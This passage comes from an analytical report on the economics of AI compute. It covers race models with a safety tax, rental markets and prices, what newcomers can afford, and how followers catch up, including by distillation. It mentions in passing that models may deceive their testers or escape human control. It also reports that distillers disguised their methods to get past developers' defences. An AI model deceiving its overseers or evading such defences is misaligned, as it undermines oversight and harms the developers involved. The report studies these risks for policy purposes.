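Safety therefore falls if θβ is larger than α, or equivalently if the safety tax exponent θ is larger than α ÷ β, the ratio of the two compute exponents. Jensen and colleagues computed how identical developers would respond to a price change and found that cheaper compute lowers safety if and only if this condition holds. They checked this by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove it for all of them.

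If α and β are both 0.5, more compute makes developers less safe when θ is above 1 and safer when it is below 1. Suppose each developer has a 90 per cent chance of causing no disaster, and each doubles its compute without changing how it divides it. At a θ of 1.5, each developer's odds of causing no disaster fall from 9 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1, or an 88 per cent chance. At a θ of 0.5, they rise to about 10.7 to 1, or 91 per cent.

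This calculation only scales everything up, whereas real developers would also reconsider the split. When the model is solved for two developers, with a disaster causing each a loss equal to half the value of the prize, their changes to the split make the effect of cheaper compute smaller but do not reverse it. Halving the price leads each to buy about twice as much compute. At a θ of 1.5, they raise the share for safety from 50 to 54 per cent, because extra safety work is worth more to a developer when a disaster is more likely. The chance that a developer causes no disaster then falls to 89.4 per cent, compared with 88.3 if the split stayed fixed. At a θ of 0.5, they cut the safety share slightly, and the chance rises to 91.0 per cent, compared with 91.5 if the split stayed fixed.

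Halving the price changes little in either case, but compute can grow by much more than that. At a θ of 1.5, a developer must multiply its safety compute by 2.8 each time it doubles its performance compute to stay as safe as before. If it starts out spending 10 per cent of its compute on safety, it needs to spend 26 per cent once its performance compute has grown tenfold, and 53 per cent once it has grown a hundredfold. A developer in a race is unlikely to keep raising the share that far.

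### What is known about the exponents

Researchers have good evidence that performance scales with compute roughly as the model assumes, at least on standard tests, but they know much less about safety. Jensen and colleagues cite studies by Askell and colleagues (2021) and Bai and colleagues (2022), in which scores on some safety benchmarks also rose with compute according to a power law, as in the model. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models got larger. If α and β are about equal, the dividing line is again a θ of about 1.

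These studies are weak evidence about powerful AI. Model size is only a rough proxy for compute, and a language model that gives harmless answers may still be hard to control once it can act on its own. The studies also do not measure θ, the exponent that most affects the answer.

There are reasons to expect a high θ. Gan assumes that more capable models develop unintended aims more often and are harder to contain. But OpenAI says its most capable models make its best safety work possible, and customers will pay for some kinds of reliability, both of which would lower θ. θ could also change as models improve, with safety getting easier as they learn to follow instructions and then much harder once they can deceive the people testing them.

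Compute may not be what limits safety research. In Gan's model of three racing developers, half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the share of compute for safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. These numbers are assumptions, but they fit the earlier point that much safety work has to be done in sequence.

Another assumption in that model matters more to the effect of cheap compute. As Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the speed of safety learning in the model depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. If every developer had twice as much compute and divided it as before, capability research would speed up but safety research would not. By the model's formula, the takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to about 14.4, leaving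 less time for safety research, and the most capable model would be about 37 per cent more dangerous in each month of use. Gan's model therefore assumes from the start that extra compute at fixed shares does not speed up safety research, a question that Jensen and colleagues leave open.

Even under Gan's assumptions, compute can improve safety a good deal if developers devote enough of it to safety research early. Developers also use compute to serve customers, which Jensen and colleagues leave out, and they could move some of that compute to safety research without slowing capability research. In Gan's calculation, this deprives customers of services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the takeoff period and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests that a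 developer can move at least some chips between these uses. Cheaper compute would make the transfer easier on customers, but a developer in a race might use the extra chips for capability research instead.

### A discount for one developer

Cloud companies give some favoured partners credits or lower prices, and governments could similarly subsidise a developer. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough discount for one developer can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as desired. The favoured developer becomes so strong that others can barely compete, and it can then use its cheap compute for safety.

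A smaller discount can do harm. The table continues the example of two otherwise identical developers with a θ of 1.5. One always pays the full price, and the other pays the price in the first column.

| Price paid by the favoured developer | Its chance of winning | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 81.0% |
| Half | 56% | 80.7% |
| A tenth | 69% | 81.4% |
| A hundredth | 82% | 84.9% |

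Halving one developer's price makes a disaster slightly more likely. Even a 90 per cent discount improves safety only slightly, and few real discounts are likely to be that large. Halving the price for both developers is worse than halving it for one, and leaves a 79.9 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The benefit of a huge discount also depends on the prize having a fixed size. A developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake would put more of its cheap compute into performance, even with no close rival.

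It also matters who receives the discount. Jensen and colleagues modeled two developers, one twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance, and let one or the other pay half price for compute. When θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, and helping the stronger developer does more harm than helping the weaker one because the wider gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is moderately high, it is better to help the stronger developer because a larger lead reduces the pressure on it, the same effect that makes a large lead safer in *Racing to the precipice*. When θ is higher still, the safest choice is to give no discount. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better than helping the weaker one whenever θ is above −1, which includes most plausible values.

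In the model, the developer that takes safety more seriously is the one that believes safety is harder to achieve. Many people would prefer to help that developer, and doing so is the better choice if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is extremely easy. If their beliefs are closer, helping the less careful developer can be safer. If either developer can cause a disaster, helping the more careful one may not be better, even if their beliefs differ greatly.

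This happens because the less careful developer cuts safety a lot to catch up when it falls behind, while the careful one gives up less. A discount for the careful developer therefore puts pressure on the rival that cuts safety more in response. Jensen and colleagues found much the same when they defined a careful developer as one that expects to lose more from a disaster. A cloud company that backs a developer with a good safety record cannot assume that this makes the race safer.

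All the developers in the model want to win, and they value safety only because a disaster would harm them. A developer that cared about safety for its own sake might use a discount quite differently. Jensen concludes in his summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks it would probably be much better to give discounts only to developers that meet some condition, such as passing a safety audit.

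### When cheap compute admits another rival

All these results concern a fixed set of developers. Jensen and colleagues warn that their model does not let developers enter the race or leave it completely. The model shows how cheaper compute changes the choices of developers already in the race (the price effect). But the worry about rented compute is mostly over what happens when cheaper compute brings in a new rival (the entry effect).

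Solving the same model for three developers instead of two gives a rough idea of what happens when another developer enters. The table shows the chance that nobody causes a disaster, under the same assumptions as before.

| | θ of 1.5 | θ of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers, original price | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Two developers, half price | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Three developers, original price | 72.5% | 71.5% |
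| Three developers, half price | 70.9% | 74.1% |

A third developer affects safety far more than the price of compute does. At a θ of 0.5, cheaper compute makes two developers safer, but if it also brings in a third, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 81 to 74 per cent.

Most of that fall comes from having more developers that could each cause a disaster, not from developers cutting corners. If three developers each have a 90 per cent chance of causing no disaster, the chance that all three avoid one is only 73 per cent. When only the winner can cause a disaster, adding a developer has a much smaller effect. At a θ of 1.5, a third developer lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 90 to 88.7 per cent, while halving the price for two developers lowers it to 89.2. The danger from new entrants therefore depends heavily on whether a losing developer can still build something catastrophic.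 A start-up with a few hundred rented chips probably cannot, but a company a few months behind the leaders might.

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed. Giving every firm more resources brings AGI sooner in expectation, however many firms there are. But whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

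UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend more on both safety and speed. The effect reverses at the critical number, so extra resources must make a catastrophe more likely when there are more firms than that. Firms expect to gain from AGI below the critical number, but above it they race despite expecting a loss. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

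Cheap compute could therefore help at first, because it gives each firm more room for safety while there are few of them. But if the low price also attracts enough newcomers to push the market past the critical number of firms, it makes a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, though customers would lose some of the usual benefits of competition.

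It is hard to tell whether today's market is above or below the critical number. Investors have valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars, so they evidently expect powerful AI to be profitable. That would suggest the market is below the critical number, but only if investors factored the risk of catastrophe into those valuations, and they may well not have.

Polborn had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In the model that Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, presents, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but a catastrophe occurs if the least restricted system crosses an unknown threshold. A developer with tighter restrictions than its rivals gains nothing by them, because the loosest system sets the danger for everybody. All developers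 therefore end up equally loose. How strongly they are tempted to loosen their restrictions further depends on:

(*N* − 1) × π ÷ (*N* × (*N* + π))

Here *N* is the number of developers and π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe. If π is 0.5, this expression falls from 0.10 with two developers to about 0.07 with five. The more developers there are, the less likely a slightly stronger AI is to change who wins, so in this case the danger is greatest with two.

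That conclusion holds only when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. If π is 5, the expression rises from 0.36 with two developers to 0.42 with three, and is still 0.40 with five. Going from two developers to three makes them more careful only if π is below 1, which corresponds to an enmity of less than one half in *Racing to the precipice*. The model also leaves out the mistakes that each newcomer may make on its own, which cause most of the entry effect in the example above. It shows that adding rivals need not make each developer more reckless, but it gives little reason to think that cheap entry is safe.

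Cheap compute may not bring in new rivals. In the example with a θ of 1.5, halving the price reduces each of the two developers' spending only from 8.1 to 7.9 per cent of the value of the prize, because each buys nearly twice as much compute to keep up with the other. A newcomer would have to buy as much as they do, so competing on equal terms would cost it almost as much as before. A low price lets in new rivals mainly when a developer needs some minimum amount of compute to compete, for example to train one good AI model, and could not previously afford it. The theoretical model leaves out the size of that minimum, which may matter as much as the price of an hour of chip time.

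## What it costs to compete with rented compute

A newcomer needs a minimum amount of compute to train a competitive model, and needs most of it at once. Cloud companies usually quote the price of one chip for one hour, which leaves out how many chips a training run takes and how long the customer has to rent them.

### How renting works

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* sorts rentals of GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual chips for AI) by length of commitment. On-demand customers pay a fixed hourly price and can stop at any time. Spot rental is cheaper when demand is low, but the provider can take the chips back at short notice. Start-ups and smaller developers mostly sign contracts of one to three years. Large AI developers dominate the four- and five-year contracts, which reserve 24,000 to 48,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips at a time. Most of the money is spent under contracts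 with privately negotiated prices, so the prices on providers' websites cover only a small part of the market.

Training a large model requires many chips working together. After each batch of text, the chips have to combine their results before they can start on the next, so they need very fast links and usually sit in the same building. A training run of 10^25 operations would take one H100 chip about 6.9 million hours. A cluster of 64 H100s would take more than 12 years, and finishing in 100 days would require about 2,900 chips. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that half of the providers it asked for 64 H100 or H200 chips had sold out completely.

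A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a model that takes a year to train may be out of date when it is finished, because rivals keep releasing new ones.

The contract can cost far more than the run. If a provider will only rent out those 2,900 chips for a full year, the bill at $2.74 per chip per hour is about $70 million, of which the run uses $19 million. The developer can use the remaining time for experiments or serving customers, or sublet the chips, as some renters did in early 2026. The developer may also need a lot of cash upfront, because some customers were agreeing to pay more than 20 per cent in advance.

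### From operations to dollars

The price of $2.74 an hour comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which reports an index of completed rentals on 16 October. The median advertised on-demand price that week was $3.53, but the two measures cover different rentals. The table below uses the lower price and assumes that an H100 does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is about 40 per cent of its peak and more efficient than the 25 per cent in the earlier example. The operations in the first two rows are calculated with the standard approximation 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

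| Training run | Operations | H100-hours | Rent | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | 290 | $800 | 1 |
| Training a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 500,000 | $1.4 million | 210 |
| A leading model of early 2024 | 10^25 | 6.9 million | $19 million | 2,900 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 69 million | $190 million | 29,000 |
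| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 650 million | $1.8 billion | 270,000 |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. The third row is a round number close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 operations for Claude 3 Opus, which used about as much compute as GPT-4. The figure for Astra is also an Epoch AI estimate, the highest for any model. Our World in Data, which publishes that estimate, notes that about half of the notable models in the database have none, including many of the newest leading ones.

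OpenAI probably trained Astra on newer chips than the H100, but this may not have made the run much cheaper. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second, but in early September 2026 it cost about 2.1 times as much to rent. OpenAI's long contracts should lower the cost, while reinforcement learning raises it because it uses the chips less efficiently. If half of a run's operations ran at 10 per cent of the chip's peak speed instead of 40, the run would cost two and a half times as much.

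Anthropic's figure is the most surprising in the table. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 operations, and many of them far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The final run for a frontier model might therefore cost less than $190 million, about a tenth of the estimate for Astra.

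That would put the frontier within reach of many more companies, but there are two reasons for caution. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Anthropic also relied on methods that got more out of each operation. A newcomer would have to learn or rediscover these methods, and searching for them is expensive.

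### What the final run leaves out

Final runs took 10 to 23 per cent of the research compute budgets of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. At those shares, a developer that spends $190 million on final runs spends between $840 million and $2 billion on research compute altogether.

Staff are also a large expense. In a 2024 study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of development costs, research staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. By that estimate, a developer spends between about 43 cents and a dollar on research staff for each dollar it spends on hardware. It also has to pay for data, including text licences and expert-written tasks for reinforcement learning.

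Developers also have to pay to serve their users. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that running an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download) on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output if the chips are busy all the time. A start-up whose users received a trillion tokens a month would pay $120,000 to $350,000 a month, or four times as much if its chips were busy only a quarter of the time. This expense is small next to training, but it grows with the number of users, and larger models cost more to run.

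### Is compute still cheap?

The computing power used to train AI models became much cheaper between 2023 and 2026. The cost of the most expensive training run rose about tenfold after inflation between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, according to Poleg in *The price of the frontier*. The largest known run by then was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is some 30 times as many as for GPT-4, if GPT-4 was the size of Claude 3 Opus, so the cost per operation must have fallen by more than half. These cost figures cover owning and powering the chips for the length of the run, rather than renting them. Rents also fell for all chips in 2025, according to Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*.

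The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Most people in the market had expected rents to keep falling, because each new generation of chips normally makes the last one less valuable. But AI agents and programming tools were using far more compute, and higher memory chip prices had made new servers more expensive, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned expansion plans. By the spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and sells price data, so it has some interest in dramatic news about the market, but other companies' data also show rents rising.

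Ornn, which runs a trading platform for compute, recorded a much steeper rise in short-term rents. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, used Ornn's index to show that the B200's rent rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. Over the same weeks, the older H200 rose from about $2.03 to $3.15. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that by 7 September the H200 rented for $4.56 and the B200 for $6.75. The H200's price had therefore more than doubled in six months. Even the H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 22 per cent in a month, to $3.28.

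Silicon Data's figures, reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, show a smaller increase than Ornn's. Spot rents for the B200 rose 28 per cent between May and November, compared with 22 per cent for one-year contracts and 14 per cent for two-year contracts. Ornn's B200 price rose about 80 per cent between late April and early December. The two companies collect data on different rentals, and short-term prices can swing a lot within weeks, so the direction is more reliable than any single percentage.

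The shortage may have started to ease at the end of the year. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, in The Information, describes a sudden surplus. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, also in The Information, cites brokers who said that some AI start-ups were quietly renting out capacity they had reserved. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic returned chips to SpaceX, which then cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) by nearly 30 per cent. He expects new curbs on Chinese companies' access to rented chips to free more capacity for American developers.

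The broad indices had not fallen much by early December. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) cites data from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn to argue that prices had been stable apart from one small drop after a change in regulation. Ornn priced the B200 at $8.92. At rents like that, a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months, so it has a strong reason to buy more. The added supply should eventually bring rents down.

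Compute therefore cost more in 2026 than the year before, but the rise alone would not have kept out a well-funded newcomer. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $12 million at the low of $1.70 an hour and $23 million at September's $3.28. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars can pay the difference if it can find 2,900 linked chips.

Renters also had trouble earning the money back. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that the prices AI companies charge their users fell during 2026 while chip rents rose, partly because of cheap open-weight models and partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A newcomer that rents its chips therefore has to pay more for them while charging its users less. The leaders face the same pressure but have far more cash to draw on. Users benefit from the lower prices. Stewart (2026) reports in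 *The Epoch Brief* that a given level of AI performance is getting cheaper faster than any earlier transformative technology did.

### Who gets the chips

In a shortage, cloud companies can choose their customers, and they have reason to prefer large, long contracts. One contract for 48,000 chips takes less work to sell than dozens of small ones and guarantees years of income. Large developers have also been renewing contracts on their older H100 and H200 clusters, which keeps those chips off the market for everyone else.

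A customer that commits for years usually pays less. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-centre companies earn per megawatt of capacity. The conversion to chip-hours in the last column assumes 480 chips per megawatt, the density SemiAnalysis gives for GB300 systems.

| Length of commitment | Yearly price per megawatt | Rough price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million | $9.50 |
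| Three years | over $20 million | $4.80 |
| Five years | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.40 |

Timing explains part of the gap. The cheapest contract, between the data-centre company IREN and Microsoft, dates from November 2025, when rents were close to their low. Long contracts are not always cheaper. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand price to secure chips for later. Still, a developer that can commit to five years of payments has a large advantage over a start-up that can pay for only one year.

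Lenders reinforce that advantage. Companies that build data centres borrow most of the money, and SemiAnalysis found that lenders want either a tenant with a high credit rating or a promise from a cloud giant to pay if the tenant does not. A start-up can offer neither, so builders have trouble getting loans for data centres that it would rent. Nvidia has been backing some of its cloud customers with guarantees of up to $118 billion in total, which may help smaller providers expand.

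Some developers get computing power from investors. A cloud company can buy shares in a developer and pay partly in credits, which the developer can spend only on that company's chips. Microsoft made part of its early investment in OpenAI this way. The developer gets compute without needing cash, and the cloud company gets a customer that will find it hard to leave. Such a deal can help a newcomer grow substantially, as it did for OpenAI and Anthropic. But the cloud company decides who gets one, so far fewer developers can get compute this way than through an open market in chips.

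In a shortage, cloud companies that also train their own models have to decide how many chips to keep for themselves. So far, they have kept renting to rivals. SpaceX agreed to provide Anthropic with compute for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but according to a comparison by Cape Fear Advisors, the deal can end at 90 days' notice after an initial period. Terms like those would be a big risk for a start-up without Anthropic's other suppliers.

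### What a newcomer can afford

Recursive Superintelligence has raised $650 million, which is a lot for a start-up. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, or about $650 million every six days. In the whole of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million. Recursive Superintelligence therefore has more to spend than Anthropic did then, but the frontier has moved a long way since.

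Suppose a start-up with $650 million spends half of it on research compute and, like MiniMax, puts 23 per cent of that compute into final runs. Its budget for final runs is then about $75 million, which buys 27 million chip-hours at $2.74 an hour. That is enough for a single run of about 4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the size of Claude 3 Opus's training run and about a twenty-fourth the size of Astra's. If the start-up spent the entire $650 million on one run, leaving nothing for staff or experiments, the run would still be only about a third the size of Astra's.

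Renting at least spares a newcomer the cost of building a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. The largest cloud companies can pay for several. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to the financial news site Parameter. But Epoch AI found that spending by the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. If they cut back, there will be less new capacity to rent.

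Almost anyone can afford to fine-tune a model. The example in the table costs $800, and a company that wanted to do it would not care if rents doubled. An ordinary start-up or a university with a grant can afford to train a small model, as long as it can find a few hundred chips for several months. A developer that does either has little chance of reaching powerful AI first, but it can build useful products on other people's work.

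Perhaps a few dozen companies could build a model close to the frontier. MiniMax did serious work on rented chips with $141 million, far less than the leaders' budgets. If 10^26 operations are enough, as Anthropic's figures suggest, the final training run costs about $190 million. A company that already knows the right methods might then complete the whole project for well under $1 billion, while one that has to find them itself could need two or three times as much.

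To match the leaders run after run, a developer has to keep increasing its compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a newcomer that could just afford this year's largest run would need about five times as much compute for next year's. It would also have to run experiments on the same scale as its rivals and serve enough paying users to fund the growth in compute. Only a developer with tens of billions of dollars a year to spend, or with a cloud company willing to spend that much on its behalf, can do this on rented chips.

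## How followers catch up, and how long it takes

A developer that cannot match the leaders' spending can still reach capabilities the leaders already have, because a given capability gets cheaper to build over time. It can wait for better methods, copy the leaders' ideas, start from an open-weight model, train on a stronger model's answers, or rent more chips, in another country if necessary. The delay before followers catch up gives everyone else time to prepare for the spread of a dangerous capability.

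### Waiting for costs to fall

Suppose that a leader spends $1 billion to reach some capability, and that the cost of reaching it again falls threefold a year. A follower with a fixed budget gets there once the cost has dropped to that budget, so:

years of delay = log(leader's cost ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

With $10 million, the follower waits log 100 ÷ log 3, or 4.2 years. If chip rents double, it waits another log 2 ÷ log 3, or about 0.6 years. A hundredfold gap in budgets delays the follower much more than a rent rise like the one in 2026.

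The threefold rate is only an example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better methods, or algorithmic progress, reduce the training compute needed for a given capability roughly sixfold a year. It puts models' scores from many tests on one capability scale and compares them with the compute used in training. Better methods added about 0.3 units of capability a year, and the same gain from compute alone would take about six times as much compute.

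That figure is very uncertain. Estimates from three families of models ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. For the models with the most efficient methods, the central estimate was a ninefold fall, with a range of threefold to fortyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold fall. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

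| Yearly fall in cost | Delay with 1% of the leader's budget | Delay with 10% | Extra delay if rents double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 8 months |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 5 months |
| 9-fold | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 4 months |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 0.6 years | 2 months |

The estimates of algorithmic progress leave out the price of chips. If methods improve sixfold in a year when rents double, the cost falls only threefold. Rents that doubled every year would therefore harm a follower far more than a single jump would.

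The smallest developers may also gain less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains depend on scale. It contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a possible gain of only 20-fold for models trained on 10^16 operations. Even the $800 fine-tuning run priced earlier uses thousands of times more compute than that, so the 20-fold figure does not apply to a company like MiniMax. It is a reason not to assume that a university group improves as fast as the frontier does.

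### Leaders gain from efficiency too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient methods. A given capability costs less to reach, which the paper calls the access effect, and a developer that keeps its spending constant gets a better model, which it calls the performance effect. If methods become six times as efficient, a leader with a hundred times the follower's budget still has a hundred times as much effective compute. The leader has usually advanced further by the time the follower reaches the old frontier.

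Pilz and his co-authors conclude that the biggest spenders will usually be the first to develop models with new dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon or escaping human control. This is a strong objection to the simplest worry, that a start-up with rented chips will build powerful AI before anyone else. Cheap compute mostly helps such a company build what others have already built, though it could still make the leaders hurry if they fear that followers will take their customers.

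The argument has exceptions. On tasks with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, extra performance stops being useful and followers catch up. Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a pathogen. A leader may also be the first to build a dangerous model but not notice the danger, which outsiders may discover only after release.

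Leading developers have also raised their spending faster than smaller ones have, and they now publish less about their methods, both of which widen the gap. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

### Copying ideas and starting from open models

Knowing that an approach works can save a follower a lot of research, as DeepSeek's quick answer to o1 showed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used 4 × 10^24 operations, perhaps a tenth as many as OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. A small team of academics also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. SemiAnalysis sees a cycle in which a leader finds something new and pulls ahead, then others work out how and close the gap.

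A follower that copies an idea still has to run experiments to make it work, and then perhaps spend three months on a training run while the leaders advance. Leaders can also copy followers' ideas, most easily when the followers publish their models. Leaders pay better too, even for junior researchers, who earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

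DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1, put the cost of training at less than $6 million by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. Early in 2025, many people took DeepSeek's success as proof that a frontier model cost that little. But the figure left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged, as well as staff and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the full compute bill was more like $24 million to $56 million. That is still remarkably cheap, but a newcomer starting from nothing could not have repeated the work for that amount.

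A follower can skip pretraining by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. It pays only for its own data, the extra training and the chips that serve its users. But it can start only from what others choose to release, and companies change their minds. In 2026 Alibaba was moving towards closed models and Meta was wavering, while Baidu had moved towards open ones after DeepSeek released R1. The follower also misses the experience of building the model, which it needs to go much further.

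Renting compute abroad gives a developer in a country short of chips the capacity to use the other ways of catching up, though it transfers no knowledge. This matters most for Chinese companies, which own few of the leading AI chips. Governments can prevent it by restricting who may rent. Epoch AI thinks the future gap between American and Chinese developers depends partly on how easily Chinese companies can rent or smuggle chips. It expects the gap not to narrow much over the next two or three years.

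### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation gives a follower thousands or millions of worked examples from a stronger model, which are more specific than an idea. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a rival's model against its terms of use is controversial.

Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would cost only about $80,000 at $2.74 per chip-hour. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The compute saving can be far larger on a single benchmark.

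Distillation works less well when the student model is small. After training on R1's answers, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a hard mathematics contest, close to R1's 79.8, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Distilled models also tend to recall fewer facts, and followers still need their own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many settings. Leaders can limit distillation further by keeping their best models for internal use.

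In a memo to Congress on 12 February 2026, reported by the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying "to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs" and of disguising its methods to get past OpenAI's defences. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) detailed the 16 million exchanges mentioned earlier. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

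In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign so far, and Tom's Hardware later put the number of training queries at 151 million in *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and described distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement".

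Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese newspaper Global Times asked for comment. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is ordinary, so his point about industry practice doesn't answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

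EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that nobody has shown how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic has a reason to attribute much of it to distillation, because it supports controls on chip exports and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. Its own figures also don't show a simple link between distillation and progress. DeepSeek made about 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, yet it was among the strongest Chinese developers.

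In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. This may allow a better test of whether distillation is essential to the followers. If it is, and the defences hold, their models should fall further behind during 2027. But a 90 per cent cut from 151 million queries would still leave 15 million, nearly as many as the three campaigns in February combined.

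### Measured lags

Testers measure a lag by finding the first frontier model that performed as well as the follower's model does now and counting the months between the two releases. To combine results from different tests, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. A 200-point advantage in ability triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

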